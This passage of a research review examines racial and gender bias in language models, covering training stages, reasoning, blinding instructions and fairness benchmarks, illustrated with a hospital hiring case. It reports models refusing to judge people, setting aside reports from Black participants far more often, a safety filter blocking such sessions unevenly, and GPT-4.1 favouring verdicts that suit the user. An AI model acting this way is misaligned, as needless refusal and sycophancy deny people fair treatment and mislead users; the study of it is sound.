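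| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| End of mid-training | 59.8 | 60.0 | 62.2 | 53.2 | 48.4 |
| After fine-tuning on good answers | 59.1 | 56.7 | 64.7 | 56.5 | 40.9 |
| After training on preferences | 59.9 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 57.9 | 41.9 |
| Finished model | 59.7 | 56.3 | 65.6 | 57.9 | 40.9 |

About 70 percent of the rise during pretraining happened in the first 1 percent of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The stereotypes it acquired tended to match word combinations common in its training text. Between the end of mid-training and the finished model, the overall score changed by one pair out of 1,677.

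The race score fell by 3.7 points over the same period, or 19 of 508 pairs. Nearly all of the drop came during training on examples of good answers, before training on preferences. An untrained model, which has no information about any group, scored 28 on sexual orientation and 57 on gender, so the wording of the pairs tilts the scores. A score of 50 therefore does not reliably indicate neutrality for each kind of bias, and changes between stages are more informative.

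Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching, but to find which internal activity produces a stereotyped preference. They disrupted the word that named the group, which changed the model's preference between the two sentences. Then they restored the original activity at one point and measured how much of the preference came back. In three families of small models, activity copied from the base model restored the trained model's preference about as well as the trained model's own activity did. Copying in the other direction also worked. If training had erased or rebuilt the representations behind these preferences, copying activity between the models should have worked badly.

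Preferences about professions strengthened by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and 10 percent in Qwen2.5 but weakened by 9 percent in Llama 3.2. Preferences about race weakened slightly in all three models.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence shows where stereotypes come from, but it doesn't show that developers can easily keep them out of a model. The pattern of biases stayed largely the same across 25 models trained on different mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit reduced the gender scores on two benchmarks, but it raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other.

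### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different tests. Sun and colleagues asked models to follow an instruction, while Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of finished sentences. Feedback training teaches a model how to respond to requests, so it could easily change how the model follows an instruction without changing those probabilities.

A model that gets better at following instructions can look more biased without acquiring stronger associations. Suppose the link between "black" and "grenade" is equally strong before and after training, but the base model often answers based on something irrelevant, such as word order. If irrelevant features decide 72 percent of its answers, half of those will look biased by chance. The association decides the other 28 percent, all of which look biased, so biased answers make up 36 + 28 = 64 percent of the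 total. If training reduces the share decided by irrelevant features to 17 percent, the share of biased answers rises to 8.5 + 83 = 91.5 percent.

Those totals nearly match the 64.1 and 91.4 percent that Sun and colleagues found. The calculation shows that biased answers can rise sharply without the stereotype getting stronger. It doesn't prove that this happened, and it can't explain why the trained model read "black" more as a color. The base model may also have guessed on many of the direct questions, where it scored 49.6 percent. If so, some of the fall to 8.1 percent came from learning to answer the question.

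Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Aligning to What?* by doing the training themselves. They applied three methods of feedback training to the base version of Llama 3 8B and repeated Hofmann and colleagues' dialect test. The base model linked both very good and very bad traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. None of the methods changed this pattern much, though associations shifted more when the prompts named a race.

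This makes it less likely that feedback training generally amplifies implicit bias in Llama 3, but it gives little reason to expect ordinary feedback to remove that bias. Training on examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into African American English didn't help much either. However, Barnhart and colleagues had limited computing power and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Meta's own assistant version, which had far more training, treated good and bad traits more alike, but it linked most traits of either kind with standard English.

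The models also differ in size. The largest that Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights, while the model whose implicit bias rose so sharply had 70 billion. Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations in larger models, so results from small models may not hold for large ones.

These studies suggest that feedback training mostly hides stereotypes. Raters can correct only the bias they see, as in the earlier example of a penalty for mentioning race, and few will judge a list of word pairs. The evidence that training makes implicit bias worse is weaker, because it comes mainly from two ambiguous words and one family of models.

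### Do models that reason show less bias?

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave the word-pairing test to four groups of models with and without reasoning. They ran the test 50 times for each of 15 stereotypes. Scores run from −1 to 1, as in the original test.

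| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without, o3 with | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The two OpenAI models may differ in ways other than reasoning. Llama had no reasoning setting, so the researchers told it to think step by step, which may be less effective than reasoning built in through training. Switching reasoning on in Gemini made almost no difference.

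Reasoning reduced the stereotype linking race with guilt the most, but had no detectable effect on pairings with skin-tone words such as "dark" and "light". Apsel and Jones suggest that these words have too many other meanings for a model to recognize the stereotype. Sun and colleagues gave a similar explanation for "black" and "white".

In a second experiment, Apsel and Jones used words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but writers tend to use "cause" with bad things and "restore" with good ones. Reasoning didn't weaken these associations in any of the models, so it doesn't make models ignore word associations in general. More likely, it lets a model apply what training has taught it about social bias, much as a reminder of race seems to have put White mock jurors on their guard.

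The scores can't show how this happens. A reasoning model might produce balanced answers from the start, or it might produce the stereotype first and then correct it, which would be closer to suppression in people. Apsel and Jones propose reading the models' reasoning to find out. Their reasoning would also reveal whether they had recognized the test, since its list of men's and women's names beside words about careers and families closely resembles a famous experiment. A model could score lower because it recognized the test and still favor men when it recommends people for jobs.

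*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests newer models with questions that either name a person's group or only hint at it through associated characteristics. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the right response is to say so. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, Claude-4.5-Haiku and GPT-5-mini did well on these when the question named the group. When the question only hinted at the group, Gemini's accuracy fell from 97 percent to 76 percent, and the other two did worse still.

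The three commercial models' bias scores were nearly the same for both kinds of question, so they may have guessed more often without consistently choosing the stereotyped person. All eight models with downloadable weights, however, showed more bias when the question only hinted at the group. The commercial models tested are their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, so these results may not hold for the most capable ones.

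The applications the hospital manager receives rarely state the applicant's ethnicity, but they may hint at it by mentioning a neighborhood or a student association. She would learn little about how the model will read Rosa Hernández's application from a test in which every question names a group.

### Reducing one bias can worsen another

Reducing one bias through training or editing can affect others. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods, none of which involved feedback training, to ten models with up to seven billion weights. Each attempt targeted one kind of bias (race, gender, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four kinds. One method added an instruction to avoid the bias, another edited the model's weights, and the other two removed a pattern of internal activity associated with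 the bias.

The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6 percent of the 160 attempts, but scores for the other three kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5 percent of checks. Similarly, Geeraert found that trying to suppress one stereotype led people to stereotype other groups more. In models, this probably happens because concepts such as religion and ethnicity overlap internally, so changing one affects the others.

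The score behind these percentages combines bias with coherence, which is how often a model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one. It equals the coherence percentage multiplied by a fairness factor, which is 1 when the model prefers stereotypes in exactly half of the cases. A model that is coherent 90 percent of the time and prefers the stereotype in 60 percent of cases scores 90 × 40/50 = 72. If a debiasing method cuts the stereotype figure to 55 percent but also cuts coherence to 75 percent, the score falls to 75 × 45/50 = 67.5, even though the model has become less biased.

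For stereotypes alone, editing the weights reduced the targeted bias in 72.5 percent of attempts, while the other methods succeeded in 35 to 45 percent. Other biases rose or fell as a side effect. Some of the largest changes were in religious bias, but the benchmark had only 78 questions about religion, so a few changed answers could move the score a lot.

Chand and colleagues recommend checking several kinds of bias after any attempt to reduce one. This seems sensible after ordinary training too, based on the figures for OLMo 2. After mid-training, its race bias score fell by 3.7 points, while its gender score rose by 3.4, its nationality score rose by 4.6, and its overall score did not change. Shifts of this size could be partly chance, and there is no evidence that the fall in one score caused the rise in the others. But a developer who checked only the race score or only the overall score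 would have missed the two increases.

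## Is being told to ignore a person's group as good as not knowing it?

The hospital manager can keep Rosa Hernández's ethnicity out of a hiring decision in two ways. She can read the whole application and try to disregard the ethnicity, or a colleague can remove it before she reads the application, which is true blinding. To disregard it successfully, she has to work out what she would have decided if she hadn't known it. People seem to be bad at this, and language models had similar trouble in 2026 tests. True blinding avoids this problem, but it can hide information that a fair manager would have used in an applicant's favor.

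### Answering as if you didn't know

The best-known evidence on people comes from research on hindsight. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and asked them to estimate the probability of four possible outcomes. For some students, the account ended with a sentence that presented one outcome as true, though it often wasn't. On average, these students gave that outcome a probability 10.8 percentage points higher than students who had read no ending.

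Fischhoff then gave endings to 80 other students and asked them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who really hadn't known. The instruction reduced the effect so little that the reduction could be due to chance.

Fischhoff's explanation is that people fit a new fact into everything else they know as soon as they learn it. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after early defeats. When asked to ignore the ending, they believed they would have found the line important anyway. A manager who knows Hernández's ethnicity may likewise read her work history differently from the start, and can't correct for a difference that goes unnoticed.

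This well-known finding has not replicated consistently. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the research, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The comparison with ethnicity is also imperfect, because an outcome is the answer to the question the students were considering, while ethnicity is only one detail among many in an application. Hindsight research therefore gives a reason to doubt that people can disregard a person's group, but it doesn't measure how much the group still affects their judgment.

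### Hiring without names

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, tested true blinding in real hiring. A French law of 2006 required large firms to use anonymous résumés, but the government never enforced it. In 2009 the public employment agency offered firms a voluntary version. According to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials, an agent picked out suitable applicants for each job. The firm then received, at random, either the applicants' ordinary résumés or versions without name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status or number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants.

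Anonymity hurt minority candidates, whom the researchers defined as immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighborhoods. With ordinary résumés, their interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below that of other candidates, and anonymity widened the gap to 13 points. The hiring gap grew too, by 3.7 points. The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* reports that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from one in eight to one in six.

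According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, this probably happened because firms could choose whether to take part. About 62 percent agreed, and these firms were already more willing than the rest to interview minority candidates. They also seem to have made allowances for gaps in employment, which were more common among minority applicants. Anonymous résumés still showed those gaps but left out the information that might have excused them.

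The trial therefore shows what blinding does to employers who are already sympathetic to minorities. Firms that discriminate had good reason not to volunteer, though blinding could help their applicants most. France abandoned the policy in 2015, partly because of these results, although a compulsory scheme might have worked differently. The Connexion reports that even among the volunteers, anonymity weakened the tendency of men to recruit men, women to recruit women and young people to recruit the young.

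An Australian trial had a similar result. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 public servants to shortlist applicants for an imaginary senior post, with or without identifying details. Hiding gender made them less likely to shortlist women and more likely to shortlist men, according to The Living Library's *Government behavioural economics ‘nudge unit’ needs a shove in a new direction*. The government team behind the trial attributed this to subtle affirmative action by reviewers who could see applicants' gender. But these reviewers knew this was only an exercise, so some may have favored women to look fair.

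The Living Library's commentary accuses the government team of inconsistency for recommending blind recruitment to counter unconscious bias, except where the team likes the results of that bias. The complaint has some merit. An employer has to decide whether it wants group membership to have no effect on hiring or wants to offset disadvantages that applicants have faced, and blinding serves only the first aim.

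*Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination* (Rinne, 2025) reviews field experiments and pilot projects in seven countries, including these two, and concludes that anonymous applications can achieve their main aims, with important cautions. Anonymous applications may also change who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with a simulated labor market, in which hiding gender and age made people who didn't fit the stereotype for a coding task more willing to apply. A trial with a fixed pool of applicants doesn't measure that benefit.

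### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Researchers can have a model judge the same application with and without the applicant's race, because the model needn't remember its earlier answers. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) uses this method to compare telling a model to ignore race and gender with actually withholding them.

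Christian and Mazor started from decision scenarios that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. In the original set, a model had written every version of each scenario, and the wording often changed along with the person's race. For example, one 60-year-old military recruit was described as "young" and another as "elderly". Christian and Mazor rebuilt 65 scenarios from fixed templates, so that only race, gender and the matching grammar varied. With four races and two genders, this gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each scenario that left out race and used the pronoun "they". In every scenario, a "yes" was good for the person.

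The two models were GPT-4.1, from OpenAI, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. Before a model chooses its next token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Subtracting the logit for "no" from the logit for "yes" gives the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". A difference of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, while "yes" is about 73 percent likely at a difference of 1 and about 95 percent likely at 3.

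Christian and Mazor measured how far each answer was from the answer to the blinded version of the same scenario. The table gives the average distances in logits.

| What the prompt told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| To ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| To answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
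| To consider only a redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from those they gave when they really lacked the information. In a typical case, race and gender changed GPT-4.1's odds of a "yes" by a factor of about 47 with no instruction and about 100 with the instruction to ignore them. The instruction most like Fischhoff's, to answer as if the model didn't know, had the worst result.

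The first three instructions also reduced most of the differences between groups, though both models still favored Black people and Qwen still favored women. Suppose a model assesses Hernández's application for the hospital, and its answer is 0.5 logits toward "yes" when her ethnicity is omitted. The answer is 1.5 when she is described as Hispanic and 0.9 when she is described as white. The gap between the groups is 0.6, and the average distance from the blinded answer is 0.7. The manager then adds "ignore ethnicity", and the answers become 3.1 and 3.0. The gap shrinks to 0.1, but the average distance grows to 2.55. The model now treats the two versions almost equally, but it recommends both far more strongly than when ethnicity is omitted.

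How much this matters depends on the decision. If the hospital ranks applicants for a single post, raising everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change who gets it. If a bank uses the model to approve loans, the same increase leads it to approve some people whom the blinded model would have rejected.

The shifts weren't uniform either. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favored men of every race by an average of 0.67 logits. When it was told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it disfavored men by 1.95 logits. Such a reversal can cancel out a bias in another scenario, so a small average gap across scenarios doesn't show that the model treats men and women alike in any particular decision.

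Some of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instruction rather than from race or gender. Christian and Mazor had one blinded prompt for each scenario, apparently with no added instruction. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer, and a sentence about discrimination could make "yes" sound like the safer reply. Researchers could separate the two causes by adding "ignore race and gender" to the blinded scenarios as well and comparing the answers under the same wording.

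A large distance in logits can also be a tiny change in probability. A model that moves from 8 logits to 12 is more than 99.9 percent sure of "yes" both times. But Christian and Mazor report that asking the models what they would have decided without the information made them much more likely to say "yes" where the blinded answer was "no", so at least for that instruction, the distance reflects different decisions.

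The last row of the table comes from a more elaborate attempt, in which the full scenario was followed by a redacted copy, written as if the model had produced it. The user then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original. The differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were still far from the blinded ones. The race and gender were still in the text from which the model predicted its answer.

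### Asking a blinded copy

Unlike a manager, a model can consult a copy of itself that has never seen the full application. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that let it send any prompt it chose to a fresh copy and read the reply. If the prompt leaves out race and gender, the copy's answer can't depend on them.

GPT-4.1 called the tool in only 24 percent of cases when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender, and in 35 percent when it had to answer as if it didn't know them. For Qwen the figures were 30 and 8 percent. Neither model called it in more than 1 percent of cases when told simply not to discriminate. The prompts they wrote for their copies also sometimes revealed the person's gender. GPT-4.1 never named the person's race or gender under the first two instructions, but it left "he" or "she" in 33 percent of its prompts after the instruction to ignore them. Qwen left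 gendered pronouns in 78 percent.

Christian and Mazor therefore tested the rest of the procedure with prompts they had correctly redacted themselves. They showed each model its blinded copy's answer and measured how often the model agreed. If the copy answers "yes" 70 percent of the time, and the model keeps 95 percent of those answers and changes 10 percent of the "no" answers to "yes", the final chance of a "yes" is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 69.5 percent. Both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. Under all three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

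The test shows that models will defer to a blinded copy, but not that they can reliably create one. A model that makes the final decision can also reintroduce the bias. Christian and Mazor repeated the procedure with 60 disputes, such as an argument between roommates about dishes, in which the copy didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83 percent of the time when it favored the user and 76 percent when it didn't. Christian and Mazor consider this knowing favoritism, since the model had seen an impartial answer. The figures show only that the model was more likely to accept verdicts that favored the user. The exchange with the copy does, however, leave a record that a manager can check.

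A hospital that can redact applications properly doesn't need the second step. It can send the model only the redacted version and use that answer.

Blinding would also leave the group it is supposed to protect worse off, as it did in France. Both models in this experiment favored Black people when their race was visible, so Black applicants would on average do slightly worse with a blinded model. People who think race should carry no weight will accept this, but those who want to offset other disadvantages will object both to blinding and to any instruction that succeeds in making a model ignore race.

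### When a model sets the whole person aside

GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B are old models by late 2026. Arnold and colleagues tested newer ones on a task where the right answer is known exactly. This let them measure what people lose when a model avoids using their race by declining to judge them.

In their game, one urn contains mostly red chips and some blue, and the other has the reverse proportions. The experimenters choose an urn and show the model one chip from it, and the model has to judge which urn it is. Another participant draws from the same urn and reports a color. The reports are true 80 percent of the time, but the model isn't told this and has to estimate the participant's reliability as a number from 0 to 1.

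Suppose 70 percent of the chips in the red urn are red, and the participant reports red. With a reliability of 0.8, the chance of that report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 if the urn is red and 0.38 if it is blue. The report should therefore multiply the odds of the red urn by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. With a reliability of 0.5, both chances are 0.5 and the report doesn't change the odds, so a model that answers 0.5 is treating the report as uninformative.

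Arnold and colleagues described the participant in 22 ways, such as "a Black male professor" or just "another participant". They tested ten combinations of model and reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering, and ran 30 sessions per description with each combination. In one case, a model set aside 13 percent of reports from a participant with no description, 17 percent from a white elementary-school boy and 77 percent from a Black elementary-school boy.

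Setting a report aside seems to be a separate decision rather than an extreme degree of distrust. If models became gradually more suspicious, some answers would fall just above 0.5. In every configuration, at most 1.4 percent of answers did, while many were exactly 0.5. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have encouraged that answer. In a rerun without the definition, the model set reports aside less often, but still did so for 27 percent of Black participants and 3 percent of white ones.

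To measure what this costs a group, Arnold and colleagues multiply the share of reports that the model sets aside by the trust each of those reports loses. If π is that share and *d* is the average reliability the model assigns when it does assess someone, then:

deficit = π(*d* − 0.5)

The widest gap came from GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models, at high reasoning effort. It set aside 46 percent of reports from Black participants and 9 percent from white ones. When it assessed them, it trusted Black participants slightly more, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. The deficits are:

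- Black participants: 0.46 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.16
- White participants: 0.09 × (0.81 − 0.5) = 0.03

Subtracting each group's deficit from the trust the model gives when it assesses someone leaves an overall reliability of 0.69 for Black participants and 0.78 for white ones, when the true figure for both was 0.8. This gap of 0.09 combines a deficit about 0.13 larger for Black participants with a 0.04 advantage for them in the sessions where the model gave a real judgment. An auditor who averaged all sessions would find the gap but not its two parts, and one who discarded the sessions without a real judgment would find only the small advantage.

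Two such effects can cancel out completely in an average. The same model set aside reports from Black male professors 27 percent of the time and from white male professors 10 percent of the time, yet the average reliability was 0.77 for both. Each percentage comes from only 30 sessions, so the exact match between the averages is partly luck.

The other configurations varied widely. The table's last column shows the average reliability for Black participants minus the average for white participants, including the reports that the model set aside.

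| Model and reasoning effort | Set aside, Black | Set aside, white | Trust when assessed, Black | Trust when assessed, white | Overall difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.017 |
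| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 | +0.050 |

Claude Opus 5 never set a report aside in 1,320 sessions, and it showed slightly more trust in Black participants. GPT-5.6 Terra, the larger OpenAI model, set aside more reports from white participants than from Black ones, the opposite of Luna. Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant racial difference on these descriptions. The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, is missing from the table because a safety filter blocked 54 percent of its sessions before it could answer, including 66 percent of those with a Black participant and 41 percent of those with a white one.

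One OpenAI model and Fable's safety filter therefore put Black participants at a clear disadvantage. Arnold and colleagues write about aligned models in general, but Opus is heavily trained and didn't behave this way, and Luna and Terra differed even though they come from the same company.

Many of the written explanations justified an answer of 0.5 by saying that the model had no information about the participant. That is a defensible starting point, although most people expect a stranger to report a color truthfully. But it doesn't explain why Luna trusted a white stranger far more. Opus sometimes also said it had no track record for the participant, but then answered 0.9.

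In Luna, the racial gap in reports set aside grew from 21 to 39 percentage points when reasoning effort went from low to high, controlling for gender and status. This needn't conflict with the word-pairing tests by Apsel and Jones, where reasoning reduced bias in some models. If reasoning helps a model apply whatever norm it has learned, it will reduce bias when the norm is to avoid stereotypes, but widen the gap when the norm is to avoid judging people whose race is known.

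### Instructions and scored outcomes

Arnold and colleagues then tried two instructions on Luna at low effort. One was a warning that the participant's reports were not always accurate. When the model assessed someone, its trust fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, which is a reasonable response. But the share of reports it set aside rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black participants and from 13 to 37 percent for white participants.

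The other instruction was to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the participant like any other. The model then set aside 63 to 93 percent of reports from every group, including participants with no description. The sessions without a description are the blinded condition in this experiment, and the instruction should only have made the other sessions resemble them. GPT-4.1 and Qwen had also changed their answers overall when told to ignore race and gender, but they became more generous, while Luna became less informative.

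Showing the model whether the reports were true did work. In a longer version of the game, the same participant made a report in each of 12 rounds, and the experimenters scored the model's estimate each time as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, counting a true report as 1 and a false one as 0. The best strategy under this rule is to state the participant's real reliability. For a participant who is right 80 percent of the time, always answering 0.8 gives an average score of 0.84 per round, compared with 0.80 for always answering 1 and 0.75 for always answering 0.5.

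Scoring alone didn't help Luna. When it was told that its estimates would be scored but was never told which reports were true, it set aside 97 to 100 percent of first reports, and its estimates stayed at 0.5 for all 12 rounds. Haiku did better with scoring alone, Sonnet and Terra set most reports aside, and Opus didn't change.

When Luna also learned after each round whether the report had been true, its average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76. It updated using Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula that adds one to the number of true reports and two to the total. After nine true reports out of 11, the rule gives 10/13, or 0.77. The formula does not use race, and Luna's estimates for Black and white participants with identical records were almost the same. In at least four of the five configurations that Arnold and colleagues tested this way, the racial gap was below 0.02 by the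 last rounds. Opus was one of these, but its gap had started in the opposite direction, with more trust in the Black participant.

The remedy works by giving the model better evidence about the person than the description provides. It doesn't involve blinding, because the description stays in the prompt throughout. The model doesn't have this better evidence in the first round, and Luna, Terra and Sonnet began by setting aside 80 to 100 percent of reports from everyone.

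A hospital is usually in the first round. It sees each applicant once and learns how well she does the job only if it hires her, perhaps a year later. It never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, so a model that wrongly rejects people like Hernández gets no feedback that would correct the error. Supervisors' ratings may also be biased, and scoring the model against biased ratings would teach it the same bias. Arnold and colleagues raise the same concern about evidence that people collect in a biased way. The method suits tasks where the outcome is known soon and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as checking whether a user's reports of broken equipment are correct.

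### What survives blinding

Removing a person's name can still leave proxies, which are details that indirectly indicate the person's group. The pronouns that GPT-4.1 left in its redacted prompts are an obvious example. Dialect is a subtler one, as Hofmann and colleagues showed with texts that never mentioned race.

A single detail can reveal almost as much as a name. Suppose 10 percent of the hospital's applicants are Mexican American, and 60 percent of the Mexican American applicants mention a Latino student association, compared with 1 percent of everyone else. Of every 1,000 applicants, 60 Mexican Americans and nine others mention one. A reader who sees the association on an application without a name can be 87 percent sure that the applicant is Mexican American.

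Christian and Mazor's experiment avoids this difficulty because its scenarios were templates in which race and gender appeared only as labels. Deleting the labels left nothing from which to infer race or gender. The dataset they adapted also had a version that implied both through names, but they didn't use it. Their finding that a blinded copy has no bias therefore holds for text with no proxies, and few real applications use such text.

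Proxies can also disadvantage a group when nobody uses them to infer who belongs to it. An employer who marks applicants down for gaps in employment will reject minority applicants more often if they have more gaps, even if she never thinks about their group. In the French trial, anonymizing résumés left the gaps visible but removed their context. True blinding guarantees only that the deleted words have no direct effect.

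The hospital could test its redaction by asking a person or a second model to guess each applicant's ethnicity from the redacted text. If the guesses are much better than chance, the model that assesses the applications could probably infer ethnicity too. Guesses no better than chance would be weaker evidence that it couldn't, since one reader may miss a pattern that another picks up.

Someone also has to keep a separate record of the information hidden from the decider. The French researchers had to know which candidates were from minorities to discover that anonymity was hurting them. A hospital that deleted ethnicity from all its files couldn't detect a similar harm.

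Stronger redaction can also remove information relevant to the job. If a colleague changes "ran a Latino student association" to "ran a student association", the manager still learns that Hernández can run an organization, but not that Hernández may know a community the hospital serves. For a post in patient services, that could be one of the best reasons to hire her.

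## Can a model notice group differences only where they matter?

If the hospital leaves the Latino student association in Rosa Hernández's application, the model has to judge when it is relevant, as it may be for a post in patient services but not for one in accounting. Most fairness tests can't show whether a model makes this distinction. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 of these tests in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 reward treating every group identically. In a typical test, researchers change the group named in a question and count any change in the answer as bias.

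A model that passed such tests perfectly could still be wrong about the law. The US compulsory draft applies to men but not women, and a synagogue can legally consider only Jewish candidates for some posts. Wang, Phan and colleagues cite medical research in which algorithms that ignored race were worse at correcting for racial disparities.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Wang, Phan and colleagues assembled eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. Four sets are about facts or law, and four require a value judgment, such as which of two insults does more harm. Each question names two groups and offers a third option that treats them alike. The right answer is one of the groups in half the questions and the third option in the other half.

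They score the answers in two ways:

- **Difference awareness** is the share of questions calling for a distinction in which the model picks the right group.
- **Contextual awareness** is the number of those correct distinctions divided by the correct distinctions plus the unwarranted ones, where the model picked a group but should have treated both alike.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions of each kind.

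| Model | Correct distinctions | Unwarranted distinctions | Difference awareness | Contextual awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always distinguishes | 90 | 100 | 90% | 90/190 = 47% |
| Rarely distinguishes | 10 | 1 | 10% | 10/11 = 91% |
| Distinguishes selectively | 80 | 10 | 80% | 80/90 = 89% |

Each measure alone would favor one of the two bad models. A model that always distinguishes between groups can't score above 50 percent on contextual awareness, even if it picks the right group every time it should distinguish. Random guessing scores about 33 percent on both measures.

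### How models score

Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B, scored at least 95 percent on two popular fairness tests but seldom reached 75 percent on the new measures. Models that did better on a general knowledge exam also had higher contextual awareness, but not higher difference awareness. The researchers could also test the base versions of five models. The versions trained to follow instructions did better than these on both measures, so later training doesn't simply make models colorblind.

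Tang, Truong and colleagues (*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, 2026) tested newer models on samples of the same questions. They put each question in 22 formats, for example with lettered or bulleted options, or with the answer before or after the explanation. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across formats, in percent.

| Questions | GPT-5.5, difference awareness | GPT-5.5, contextual awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, difference awareness | Claude Sonnet 4.6, contextual awareness |
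|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religions in different countries | 20–30 | 22–37 | 24–29 | 31–44 |
| Groups overrepresented in a job | 85–90 | 52–56 | 62–87 | 50–75 |
| US discrimination law | 75–79 | 77–89 | 81–86 | 64–73 |
| Grounds for asylum | 46–68 | 54–78 | 60–74 | 57–64 |
| More harmful assumption | 14–40 | 96–99 | 51–64 | 89–99 |
| More harmful phrase | 26–55 | 86–93 | 34–58 | 91–98 |
| Affirmative action | 70–88 | 74–86 | 76–97 | 62–72 |
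| Cultural appropriation | 47–61 | 95–99 | 68–85 | 78–95 |

Neither model is consistently colorblind or difference-aware. On questions about jobs, GPT-5.5 scores much like the model that always distinguishes between groups. On questions about harmful assumptions, it rarely distinguishes between them when it should, and almost never when it shouldn't. Averaging the eight sets would hide both problems, and Wang, Phan and colleagues advise against it.

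Tang and colleagues report that format explained a median of 90 percent of the variation in difference awareness, and that changing it could change how the models ranked. The 90 percent refers to variation within one model's scores on one set of questions, where the only other source was chance differences between repeated runs, so it doesn't show that format matters more than which model is answering. GPT-5.5's difference awareness on legal questions varied by only four points across all 22 formats. On harmful assumptions it varied by 26 points, so a result from a single format would be weak evidence of the model's overall performance there.

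### What happens when users ask for an unbiased answer

Wang, Phan and colleagues also added instructions from earlier research, such as a request to make sure the answer "is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes". In three of the larger models, difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on value judgments, but factual answers got worse too. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might say after the instruction that neither sex was. The exception was asylum claims. The researchers suspect the instruction made models more willing to grant one group's claim than to deny both.

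The same thing can happen in ordinary conversation. In January 2025 the researchers asked Google's Gemini for actors to play the last emperor of China and told it not to rely on stereotypes. It suggested Benedict Cumberbatch, Oscar Isaac and Riz Ahmed.

By contrast, instructions that encouraged attention to group differences raised difference awareness, mainly on value judgments. But they generally lowered contextual awareness, because the models also made more distinctions where none was called for. A general instruction in either direction changes how often a model distinguishes between groups without making it better at recognizing when it should. A hospital that wants a model to consider Hernández's background only when it is relevant would have to specify when that is.

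### Do models lack the ability or take a shortcut?

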